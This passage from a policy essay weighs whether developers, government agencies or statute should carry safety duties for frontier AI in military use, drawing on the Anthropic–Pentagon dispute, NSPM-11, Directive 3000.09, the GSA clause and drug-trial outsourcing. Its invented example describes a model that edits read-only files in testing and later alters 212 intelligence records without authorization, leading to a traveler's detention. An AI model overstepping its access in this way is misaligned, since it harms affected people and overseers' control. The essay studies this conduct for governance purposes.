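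According to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), when someone downstream removes a model's safeguards, the developer's liability should fall and the deployer's should rise. With a government-specific model, however, the developer usually removes them on the client's instructions, so neither can claim that the change was made without its knowledge or consent.

### Objections and replies

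Much of the evidence against this view concerns secrecy. The most important is Anthropic's statement to the appeals court that it has no visibility into its deployed models. Two months before that filing, Axios quoted conflicting accounts from people familiar with the matter. One doubted that Anthropic could see enough of the Pentagon's operations to be comfortable with every use, while another said that it could and was confident that users were following its policies. A court filing deserves more weight than an anonymous source, although Anthropic was trying to show the court how little control it had.

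Defenders of the view can reply that a developer's inability to monitor its model results from how the parties set up the system. If OpenAI's description of its own deal is accurate, cloud hosting and cleared staff let a developer monitor a classified deployment. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) adds that cloud systems are easier to cut off if something goes wrong. This seems a good reply about monitoring, but a filter that checks requests and answers cannot detect what an officer does with an answer. *Regulating AI Agents* also points out that developers cannot fully anticipate the risks that arise once someone connects a model to particular tools. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), users, here the client, understand best how they will use a system but may not know about failures that others found earlier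 in the supply chain.

The Pentagon objects that private firms should not decide military questions. Officials told Axios that the military could not argue over individual uses with a supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that American troops would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". Government lawyers went further in March, arguing that a company able to disable or alter its technology in wartime was itself a danger (Frenkel, 2026, *U.S. says Anthropic is an 'unacceptable' national security risk*).

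Anthropic agrees with the principle. In a statement that Anthropic quotes in its complaint, Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". A developer can answer for how often its model mistakes an airliner for a drone without deciding when to open fire. Anthropic insisted on two limits. It opposed lethal autonomous weapons because it had not trained or tested Claude for them, which is a claim about the product. It opposed mass surveillance partly because Congress wrote the existing rules before such tools existed, which is a view about what the law should be rather than about the product. The cost argument therefore supports the developer's authority over the first limit much better than over the second.

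The government's complaint about control is a more serious problem for this view. A developer needs some control over a deployed model to prevent harm easily, but the government treated the possibility of such control as a security risk. Anthropic defended itself by saying that it had no such control. If that was true, it was a poor candidate to answer for what happened after delivery.

Another worry is that a careful developer will lose the work to a rival that drops its safeguards. OpenAI announced its classified deal hours after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, though OpenAI says its terms are stricter than Anthropic's were. Anthropic now accepts a version of this worry. It used to promise to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, but it dropped the promise, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest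 protections would set the pace. GovAI fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

This objection is strong against voluntary safeguards but weaker against a duty that binds every developer. A rival that had to pay for harm could not undercut its competitors for long by skipping precautions. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer all AI companies the same terms it had, which would also help if they accepted them. A duty in only one company's contract gives no such protection, because the client can take its business elsewhere.

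Liability may also make developers less candid. Sharkey expects lawsuits to force out information about risks, as they have with medicines. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, which he finds especially disturbing because society relies on developers to discover them. Both effects are plausible, but drug companies must submit extensive trial evidence before they can sell a medicine. Without a similar requirement for AI, a developer may reasonably fear that a frank test report will become evidence against it. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation in advance, with government bodies or neutral experts checking the developer's work.

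### The four duties in the invented example

On this view, the developer failed in its duty to test. It delivered the model after seeing it edit read-only files in 3 of 400 runs. It should have retrained the model or found out what access the model would have. The integrator needed a license from the developer, so the developer could have required the list of tools as a condition of the license and repeated the tests with the write tool connected.

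The duty to accept the remaining risk fits this view least well. The developer could decide whether the model was fit to deliver, and could have delivered it for read-only use. But it did not know that an allied country's border police relied on the agency's records, so it could not weigh what a wrong rating might do to a traveler. An agency official would still have to sign to accept the remaining risk. A strict holder of the view would add that the signature did not release the developer from liability for a fault it already knew about.

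The developer would pay the agency's $3 million repair bill, which is 7.5% of the contract price, and compensate the traveler. If it had known this in advance, it would probably have charged more or refused to let anyone connect the write tool. It could also fairly ask the integrator to pay a share, since read-only access was the cheapest precaution.

The developer would begin reporting before the model entered service, by sending a warning about the three runs directly to the official who was going to sign. After that, it would need cleared staff or automatic alerts. An alert about unauthorized changes could have reached the developer on October 1, four days before the police stopped the traveler, instead of on October 30.

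## The view that the government client answers

To catch the altered records in time, the developer in the invented example would have had to monitor a live intelligence system permanently. People who want the government client to answer for safety think an agency should not have to rely on a supplier in this way. The agency has the legal authority and its own staff on site, so they think it should test the model, decide whether it is good enough, pay for any harm and investigate failures. In their view, the company supplies a product, like a truck maker, and has no further say in how the agency uses it.

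The Trump administration has turned much of this view into policy. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which the president signed on June 5, 2026, describes an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from elections through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission.

### The case for the client

Voters can remove a president, Congress can question a defense secretary and cut the budget, and a court-martial can try an officer. None of them has comparable power over a software company's board. Under the law of war, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do and cannot transfer that responsibility to a supplier by contract. Sharing responsibility may also make everyone less careful, if the officer can blame the model and the company can blame the officer. A bill in the U.S. Congress, S. 4697, would attach responsibility for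 an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to a "designated commander," defined as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over it. Investigators would then know whom to question, though that officer may understand the model no better than anyone else.

Only the client knows what the model is for. Suppose a model misidentifies one vehicle in twenty in satellite photographs. That error rate is far too high for choosing targets, but it may be fine for sorting 100,000 old pictures that no analyst would otherwise open. The developer sees the same rate in both cases. The agency knows which job the model will do, how many people will check its answers and what harm a mistake would do, but it often cannot tell the developer because the information is secret.

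Officials object most strongly to a supplier having a veto. A company might withdraw a model in the middle of an operation because it objected to the operation, or because new owners had changed its policy. An automatic filter could also wrongly treat a casualty evacuation plan as forbidden. Trump therefore ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* points out that a company therefore cannot withdraw a deployed model on its own, even if it has safety concerns.

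This is a good argument against sudden withdrawal, but it does not justify removing every power a supplier might have. A contract could let a developer leave on 90 days' notice, with a substitute model ready. The same order also directs agencies to bring in models from several suppliers, which makes losing any one of them less dangerous. A ban on unapproved changes may also slow safety repairs, because the developer has to wait for an official to agree. OpenAI's claim to "full discretion" over its filters is hard to reconcile with the June policy unless the government approved such updates in advance, and OpenAI's published terms do not make clear whether it did.

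If the supplier cannot switch the model off, someone in the government must be able to. So a client that insists on sole control becomes responsible for noticing when the model has gone wrong and stopping it.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* separates the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic into the questions of who controls a deployed system and what that system may lawfully do. The ban on switching off models deals with control. Defense Secretary Hegseth had already given the Pentagon's answer on permitted uses in January.

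### The Hegseth memo

Hegseth's January 9 memo on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) gave the under secretary for acquisition until July 8 to put standard "any lawful use" language into all of the department's contracts for AI services. Hegseth also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The instruction was already taking effect in OpenAI's February agreement and the eight agreements of May 1.

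These passages concern who decides on uses, but the memo's treatment of speed matters more for safety. Hegseth wrote that the department had to accept that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research usually means getting a model to do what the people responsible for it intend. He told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. The office must also report monthly on how fast it deploys the memo's seven priority projects. The memo includes measures of how much people use the systems and how much the systems help the mission, but none of how often a model fails.

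A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The sentence in which Hegseth listed the "blockers" he wanted to remove mentions "test and evaluation and certification". This could mean obstacles that hold up testing, or testing itself. The second reading is more likely because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding".

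The argument for speed is serious, because soldiers can die when a useful tool arrives late, and a rival army may not wait. But the balance between delay and error differs from task to task. A month's delay does little harm if the model drafts travel orders. It may do great harm if the model detects incoming drones, but a wrong answer there may be just as harmful. Hegseth settled the question for the whole department at once, in effect accepting a category of risk before anyone had test results for a particular system. The memo is therefore a clear case of a client taking responsibility for a risk without weighing it.

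### What Directive 3000.09 requires of the Pentagon

The Pentagon's older rules on autonomous weapons require much more of the department. Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012, and its first major update took effect in January 2023, according to Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive permits such weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person must approve every shot.

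The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text, puts most of the work on the department's own officials:

- **Before formal development**, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. They check that the design allows for human judgment and limits the consequences of failure, that a test plan exists, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.
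- **Before fielding**, the vice chairman and two under secretaries (one of them new to the case) must approve it again. They check the results of tests under realistic conditions, the training of operators, the final legal review and the arrangements for monitoring.
- **After fielding**, the department must test changes to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions or targets become substantially different from those the officials approved.
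- **In use**, commanders must keep to the conditions under which the department tested and approved the weapon, and trained operators must have a clear way to switch its functions off.

The directive defines minimizing failure as reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This amounts to residual risk acceptance, with senior officials deciding what level is acceptable.

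Many uses of a frontier model fall outside these rules, because the directive does not cover cyber operations, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. It would not have covered the model that rewrote 212 intelligence records. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected, needs testing but no senior review, even if its software suggests the targets. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. Lawmakers have drafted a text, collected by the Emerging Technology Observatory, that would require the defense secretary to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days.

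Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons, cited a 2019 finding that no weapon was then known to have gone through the senior review. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) called the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

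The rules may also be about to change. Trump's June order gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*), but the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked how the department would protect troops and allies if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

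### The client as tester, lawyer and judge

A client that answers for safety needs staff who can judge whether a model is safe. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report in which GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in the field. But four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches those tenets had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to judge the department by, and some were at an early stage. Still, the department agreed with GAO's recommendation to deal with the understaffing but had not done so by October 22.

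Supporters of the view can answer that a client does not have to do the testing itself. A transport ministry answers for a bridge without employing everyone who tests the steel. Trump's order also gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review, and called for a test range for national security AI if the money is available. The reply is fair in principle, but however well the department can test today, it is harder to build up testing staff under a secretary who seems to consider testing one of the obstacles.

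Another objection is that a lawful use can still be unsafe. No law forbids an agency to let an unreliable model edit its files. The law of war requires precautions to spare civilians but does not specify how often a language model may misread a photograph. Defense One (2026) read Hegseth's clause to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general, not a higher one for AI.

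The reply is that "any lawful use" limits what a *supplier* may forbid, while the department remains free to set stricter rules for itself, as it did in Directive 3000.09. This is correct, and critics of the clause sometimes miss it. But the department can also relax its own rules. Hegseth's board may waive requirements that are not in statute, and he told the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memo. A supplier's usage policy, whatever its faults, was a limit that the department could not change alone.

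The client also interprets the law that binds it. Under Directive 3000.09, the lawyers who review a weapon work for the department that wants it. The privacy advocacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of giving "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The memorandum gives nobody a right to sue the government for breaking it. This wording is standard in presidential orders, but it leaves enforcement to the officials concerned.

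Defenders of the client can fairly say that a company is no better a judge of what is lawful. Its executives also interpret the law to suit themselves, and nobody elected them. Congress can write clearer rules if it dislikes the department's reading, and Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that a Senate committee approved some in 2026. GAO's survey shows that outside scrutiny happens. These points defeat the claim that the company should decide what is lawful. They give much weaker support to the claim that the client should check itself, because Congress can only correct a reading of the law that it knows about.

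### Use and making

The arguments for holding the government client responsible are nearly all about how a model is used. An agency has legal authority and knows the mission, and a supplier's veto over its decisions would be dangerous. These are reasons for the agency to decide how to use the model and to answer for that decision, but they don't explain why it should answer for a fault in training that it had no way to detect. Similarly, a police force answers for a wrongful shooting, but the manufacturer answers for a pistol that fires when someone drops it.

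The official texts differ in how far they support this view. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable", but for obligations about how AI is used, which concern censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. Another clause requires agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust and controllable by design, which makes them answerable for choosing a well-made product. The ethical principles in Directive 3000.09 go furthest, holding department personnel responsible for the "development, deployment, and use" of AI.

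The broad principle fits a missile that the department commissions from the design stage better than a commercial model whose training ended before any official saw it. The directive also requires personnel to have an appropriate understanding of how developers built the AI, with auditable data sources and design documents, and requires the department to show before fielding a weapon that it can have it reprogrammed quickly if it misbehaves. An agency that uses a company's model without holding its weights or training records needs the company's help to meet either requirement.

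Use and making also overlap when a client asks for a government-specific model. An agency that orders fewer refusals has made a decision about use, and the developer then builds it into the model. It seems reasonable for the agency to answer for the refusals it wanted gone, and for the developer to answer for side effects, for example if the tuning also made the model more likely to invent sources. In the invented case the decisions divide as follows:

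| Decision | Who made it | Use or making |
|---|---|---|
| Set a target refusal rate | Agency and developer | Both |
| Deliver a model that had edited read-only files in 3 of 400 runs | Developer | Making |
| Connect a tool that could write to live records | Integrator | Making, since it changed what the whole system could do |
| Sign the risk acceptance without reading the appendix or the tool list | Agency | Use |
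| Ask the model to find duplicate records | Agency's analyst | Use |

The view therefore works best for risk acceptance. The official who signed on May 29 had the authority to refuse, and both warnings were somewhere in the agency. The view also gives the agency a good reason to run its own tests with the write tool connected, because only the agency could have tried the model on realistic records. It is harder to apply to payment, because if the agency absorbed the whole $3 million loss, the developer would have little financial reason to spend $300,000 on retraining unless the agency paid for that too. The agency seems well placed to handle reporting because it can see the logs, but the fault may exist in copies of the model at other agencies, and only the developer is likely to know where those are.

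Even the agency's part depended on the developer. Its official could have learned about the file edits only from the developer's appendix, and an "any lawful use" clause does not require a developer to write one.

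## The view that duties should be divided in writing, as in drug trials

Drug companies often depend on hired firms for knowledge of their own products, much as the agency in the invented example depended on the developer's appendix. A company with a new medicine commonly pays a contract research organization (CRO) to run some or all of the clinical trials. The company is the trial's sponsor, so it starts the trial and is responsible for it to the regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 1987 the FDA has let sponsors transfer any or all of that responsibility to a CRO, provided they do so in writing.

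Applied to a government AI contract, this method would divide responsibility for safety between the developer and the client. They would list each duty in writing, name who holds it, and agree in advance who holds any duty left off the list.

### How a sponsor hands over its duties

A sponsor starts with all the duties. Under the rules of the FDA, it must choose qualified investigators (the doctors who run the trial at each site), tell them what they need to know, monitor the trial, keep it to the plan, and promptly warn the regulator and every investigator about significant new risks. Handing some of this to a CRO involves five steps:

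1. **The sponsor chooses what to hand over.** The definition in the eCFR, the official online edition of US federal regulations, covers any independent contractor that takes on one or more of a sponsor's obligations. A CRO may have one narrow job or run the whole trial.
2. **The sponsor describes the transfer in writing.** The rule on this is 21 CFR 312.52, which FDA's *Transfer of obligations to a contract research organization* (2001) sets out. The document must describe each duty the CRO takes on. If the CRO takes on all of them, one general statement is enough.
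3. **The sponsor keeps the rest.** If the document leaves out a duty, the sponsor still holds it.
4. **The sponsor tells FDA.** Its application to run the trial must include the CRO's name and address, the study, and a list of the duties transferred, according to FDA's *New drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations*.
5. **The CRO answers to FDA directly.** It must follow the regulations that apply to the duties it has taken on, and FDA can act against it just as it could against a sponsor.

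Because the sponsor keeps any duty the document leaves out, it has good reason to read the document closely. Ann Meeker O'Connell, then an FDA official, told the trade press in 2011 that sponsors run into trouble when there is "a lack of clarity in the transfer of obligations" (Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sponsors and CROs both have key role in quality; FDA* (2011)). The parts of the Pentagon's AI agreements now public include no such rule for omitted duties, so outsiders cannot tell who holds them.

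The CRO's direct accountability to FDA matters just as much. A firm that owes duties only to its client can hope the client will forgive or hide a failure, but that is less likely to work if a government inspector can also inspect the firm.

### What the sponsor cannot hand over

International guidance is stricter about which duties a sponsor may transfer. The International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, adopted the current version of its good clinical practice guideline, E6(R3), in January 2025 (ICH 2025). The FDA published it as final guidance that September (Galio 2026, *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*), so in the United States it is recommended practice rather than law.

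Under the guideline, a sponsor can transfer any of its activities but keeps ultimate responsibility for them, including for the safety of the volunteers and the reliability of the data. According to a summary from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2026), the sponsor should vet a service provider before hiring it, monitor its performance during the trial, and make sure someone deals promptly with problems that affect safety or data. Before work starts, the two sides should have a written agreement that defines their roles and how to report incidents.

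| | 21 CFR 312.52 | ICH E6(R3) |
|---|---|---|
| What the sponsor can transfer | Responsibility for any or all of its obligations | The work, but not ultimate responsibility for it |
| A duty the document leaves out | Stays with the sponsor | Stays with the sponsor |
| Overseeing the CRO | Not mentioned in the rule on transfers | The sponsor vets and monitors the CRO |
| Force in the United States | Binding regulation | Guidance |

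On paper, the binding American rule lets a sponsor give up more responsibility than the guideline does. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because Meeker O'Connell also listed sponsors' limited real-time oversight as a cause of problems.

The guideline seems the better model for government AI. If a rule let an agency sign over every safety duty in one sentence, an agency in a hurry would be tempted to do so, and the developer, which cannot see the mission, would then hold duties it could not carry out.

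### Rennes and Cetero

In January 2016 the French contract research organization Biotrial was testing an experimental drug, BIA 10-2474, on healthy volunteers in Rennes for the Portuguese company Bial. On January 10, one man in a group taking 50 milligrams a day fell ill and went to hospital. The next morning the staff gave the rest of the group another dose. The man who fell ill first died on January 17, and several others developed neurological symptoms.

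That May, France's social affairs inspectorate reported that Biotrial had not found out enough about the sick man's condition before giving the next dose. Biotrial had also not told the other volunteers about him, so they had no chance to reconsider taking part. The inspectors blamed Biotrial and Bial for alerting the French medicines regulator late. A separate committee of experts thought the drug was the most likely cause, probably through effects on something other than its intended target, and criticized the large step up in dose.

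Bial and Biotrial had divided the work, but this did not help the volunteers on the morning of January 11. Biotrial already knew about the hospital admission and could have withheld the dose. The trial seems to have lacked a rule that one unexplained hospital admission stops the next dose until someone has reviewed the case. The European Medicines Agency's guidance on early human trials, revised in 2017, covers criteria for stopping. A comparable rule for an AI model would cut off its access to live records after its first unauthorized change, without waiting for a meeting.

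Cetero Research, an American CRO, had a laboratory in Houston that measured the amount of a drug in blood samples, and drug companies relied on the results when they applied to sell medicines. In July 2011, after two inspections the previous year, FDA announced that it doubted all the work the laboratory had done between April 2005 and June 2010. It cited at least 1,900 instances in which the technicians recorded as doing the work had not been at the site at the time. FDA also suspected that staff had manipulated samples to make failing tests pass.

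The FDA accused Cetero, but the drug companies that had hired it did much of the work of correcting the problem. They had to work out which of their applications relied on Houston data and, where necessary, repeat the studies or have another laboratory reanalyze the samples. Cetero filed for bankruptcy protection in March 2012, so clients had a poor chance of getting their money back.

This gives every sponsor a reason to audit its CROs before something goes wrong, though it seems hard on companies that were deceived. An agency that accepted a developer's false test report would be in the same position only if someone could make the agency withdraw the model and test it again.

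Neither case shows whether outsourcing makes trials worse in general. Good evidence is scarce, and simple comparisons mislead because companies do not choose at random which trials to outsource. The economist Pierre Azoulay found in a 2004 study of drug development that companies tended to give CROs the data-heavy projects and keep the ones that needed more scientific judgment, so a difference in quality might reflect the type of project. If the same pattern held for AI, an agency would outsource routine checks and keep the open-ended search for unexpected behavior for itself, but most of the people who are good at that search work for the developers.

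### The General Services Administration's clause

The nearest American counterpart for AI is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the contracts other US agencies use to buy commercial goods and services. Clause 552.239-7001 mainly protects government data that passes through a large language model, but it also has rules on testing, suppliers and changes to the model. It applies to GSA's own contracts, not to agreements like the Pentagon's prototype deals.

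The first public version of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released in March 2026, would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The system would not have been allowed to refuse a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", although the supplier would not have had to retrain the model. A contractor using another company's model would have been responsible for that company's compliance with the whole clause.

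That last term resembles the ICH approach in keeping one party responsible whoever does the work. But a drug company can choose among many CROs and inspect their laboratories, while a small contractor that resells access to a frontier model has almost no power over the company that trained it.

The June version replaced the single rule with four roles, which Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes:

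- **Developer:** designs, trains or makes available the underlying model.
- **System operator:** hosts and runs the model.
- **System integrator:** chooses the model and adapts it for a particular use, including its instructions, data sources and guardrails.
- **Service provider:** delivers the finished application to government users.

Each role had its own flow-down clause, a set of terms that the main contractor must pass on to a supplier. In the invented example, the developer would have had the first role and the integrator the other three. The contractor could instead collect attestations, signed statements from suppliers that they had met the requirements. Cetero's clients had also relied on paperwork, and Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, warn that relying on attestations depends heavily on the statements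 being accurate.

The June draft came closer to the FDA's method than anything else in American AI contracting, but it assigned duties by type of company, whereas a drug sponsor lists them one by one. Assigning duties by type is quicker and makes it less likely that one is left out, though it works badly where roles overlap. With guardrails, for example, the developer trains some refusals into the model and the integrator can add or loosen others.

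GSA also dropped the "any lawful" license in June and limited the government to the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order. At the time, the Pentagon was doing the opposite, putting "any lawful use" into its own AI contracts. Lawyers disagreed about whether GSA had dropped the ban on refusals too. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) reported in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that it had, while Letson and her colleagues at another law firm listed the ban among the terms that had barely changed. Dividing duties in writing relies on careful wording, so it is a problem if specialists cannot agree on whether a model may refuse a request.

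#### What contractors said

GSA took comments until August 3 and received more than 75. Many objected that contractors would have to control companies they have no power over. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) objected that GSA had written the clause as if contractors owned and ran the models, when most only integrate or use them. The software industry group BSA complained that contractors cannot "flow up" requirements to model developers. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called the duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable. This objection makes sense, since people can download these models without signing anything.

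Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the clause. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that an Nvidia executive also objected, writing that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

#### The clause now in force

GSA largely sided with Nvidia. At the end of September it issued the clause as a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its regulations before formally changing them. The clause took effect on October 19, and GSA planned to add it to its main catalog of commercial suppliers in early November. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come, and GSA has given no date for it. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) still described the rulemaking as a future step on November 27.

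The table shows how the main terms changed.

| | March draft | June draft | In force from October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers covered | Every company providing the AI system, through the contractor | Four roles, each with its own terms | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
| Contractor's duty toward suppliers | Responsible for their compliance | "Due diligence" in choosing and overseeing them | "Best efforts" to vet them |
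| Government's right to suspend the model | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Cost of removing the model after termination for cause | Contractor pays, with no cap | Cap, with the percentage left blank | Cap of 25% of the affected order |

The final clause drops the four role definitions, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The main contractor must still pass the terms on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a model that processes government data, but the clause now defines a "subcontractor" as a supplier that itself handles such data.

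This protects privacy, because a company that never sees the data cannot leak it, but it makes much less sense for safety. A developer that hands over a copy of its model and never sees a government prompt may fall outside the clause, even though it knows more than anyone about how the model fails. The contractor must provide guidance and documentation where compliance depends on how someone configures the model, but it can only pass on what the developer has told it.

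The government can also run automated tests of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. The June draft let it do this without notice and keep its test questions secret, unless it relied on a finding of bias to penalize the contractor. Secrecy makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But testing is optional, so an agency short of staff could go years without doing it. Under the March draft, the government did not have to share the results with the supplier. A drug sponsor, by contrast, must promptly tell its investigators about a significant new risk.

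Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) that she supports testing for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could use the phrase to reject models whose answers they dislike. A government that uses its tests for that purpose will have less time to check whether the model alters files without permission.

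The contractor also has seven days to tell the government about a material change that significantly weakens the model's guardrails or makes its answers worse. This is probably the clause's most useful safety provision, though a model could run for most of a week with weaker guardrails before its users heard about it. GSA's June draft required "eyes off" handling, with technical controls to stop the supplier's staff from reading government data. That would protect secrets, but it would also stop a developer from reading the exchange in which its model misbehaved. The final version allows technical support and security providers access as far as the contract requires, which may be enough for an investigation if the agency asks for one.

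Of the four duties, the clause covers testing and reporting in part, including a 72-hour notice for violations. It covers payment only for the cost of removing a model, and it does not name an official to accept the remaining risk. The March draft had no default rule, like the one in FDA's rule, for duties left unassigned, and the law firms do not mention one in their accounts of the later versions.

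### The invented example with a written list

Suppose the agency, the developer and the integrator had signed a list of duties on February 2, with the agency in the role a sponsor has in a drug trial.

| Duty | Who holds it | What would have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model by itself | Developer | It sends every failed run to the official who will sign, as well as to the program office |
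| Test the model with its tools | Integrator, with the developer's test files | It repeats the 400 trial runs with the write tool connected |
| Accept the remaining risk | Agency, which cannot transfer this duty | The official signs after reading both sets of results |
| Stop the model | Integrator | It cuts off write access after the first unauthorized change |
| Report misbehavior | Integrator | It tells the agency and the developer, and gives both the logs |
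| Pay for repairs | Whoever failed in a listed duty | The parties argue about a short list rather than the whole project |
| Anything not on the list | Agency | The agency has a reason to look for gaps before it signs |

The list would have made the biggest difference on May 29. The official would have seen the warning about unauthorized edits, which occurred in 0.75% of test runs, together with the warning about the new write tool. If real tasks went wrong at the same rate, independently of one another, the chance of at least one unauthorized edit in 100 tasks would be 1 − 0.9925^100, or about 53%. Given that figure, the official could have approved the model for reading only, with almost no effect on the mission.

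The list has a weakness too. Nobody knew in February which tools the integrator would connect, because it did not send its list of tools until May 22. The default would have given the missing duty to the agency, so investigators in October would have known whom to blame, but it would not have made anyone run the test in May. Drug trials deal with this through the protocol, the trial's detailed plan. A sponsor normally has to submit any protocol change that significantly affects safety to FDA before making it. The AI contract could likewise treat a new tool as a change that reopens the list and requires a new signature.

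The developer might reasonably object that the integrator's tests are only as good as the test files, and that the developer will be blamed if they miss something. That blame seems fair, because the developer chose the 400 runs. It should answer for choosing the wrong tests, and the integrator should answer for not running them.

### Where the comparison fails

The most important difference is that a drug sponsor faces an outside regulator. FDA can put a trial on hold, inspect the sponsor and the CRO, and refuse to accept their data. A sponsor that writes a careless list of duties therefore risks losing the right to sell the drug, and it has to send the list to FDA. A defense department can field a model even if its list is careless, because its own officials judge whether the tests were good enough and can waive many of the department's rules. Congress and the auditors at GAO get involved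 only afterwards, if at all.

A regulator does not guarantee safety. The French authorities had approved the Rennes trial, and inspectors took years to uncover what was happening in Cetero's laboratory. But in both cases a regulator outside the contract could demand the records, publish the findings and, in Cetero's case, make the clients repair the damage. Without a regulator, the agency and the developer could both prefer to ignore a failure, and they could do so without breaching the contract.

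The parties' roles in a drug trial also differ from those in a government AI contract. A drug sponsor pays for the trial, owns the drug and expects to profit from it, so it makes sense for unlisted duties to fall on the sponsor. In a government AI contract the agency pays for and uses the model, but the developer usually owns it and sells versions of it to other customers. Leaving unlisted duties with the agency makes sense for decisions about how the model is used, but not for faults in how it was made, and a developer that knew about such a fault would have an incentive to keep it off the list. It would be fairer for the agency to keep unlisted duties related to the model's use and for the developer to keep those related to how it was made.

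A drug trial also has a fixed plan, a set number of volunteers and an end date, and the drug stays the same throughout. A model built under contract may change every few months and gain new tools and users in between. A list of duties stays current only if someone updates it after each change, and busy offices tend to neglect this work because it is dull.

People in a trial have at least agreed to take part and can leave. The inspectors in Rennes treated the failure to tell the other volunteers as a serious breach because it denied them that choice. The traveler whom border police held for two days never had a choice, and no one had a duty to tell him that a model had altered his record. The agency, the developer and the integrator could divide every duty perfectly among themselves and still give him no way to complain.

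GSA is slightly more independent than the Pentagon because it writes terms for models that other agencies will use. But it is still a buyer, and nobody outside the government has to approve its terms. The Pentagon's prototype agreements do not go through GSA.

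## The view that the law must settle it

A drug sponsor has reason to write its list of duties carefully because Congress gave the FDA power over the trial. Some lawyers and legislators think government AI needs a similar basis in law. They want legislators, rather than the developer and the agency, to decide who tests a model and who accepts the remaining risk. A public statute would bind every developer and every agency, and contracts would fill in the details.

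### Regulation by contract

Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, makes the fullest case against private bargains. She calls the current American system "regulation by contract" because the rules for military AI increasingly come from separate deals between the government and individual suppliers.

A contract binds only the parties that signed it. OpenAI's ban on domestic surveillance covers only OpenAI's models, so it would not stop the Pentagon from using another company's model for the same surveillance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff he expected at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, to in effect offer to do whatever the government wanted. A statute with the same ban would bind both companies.

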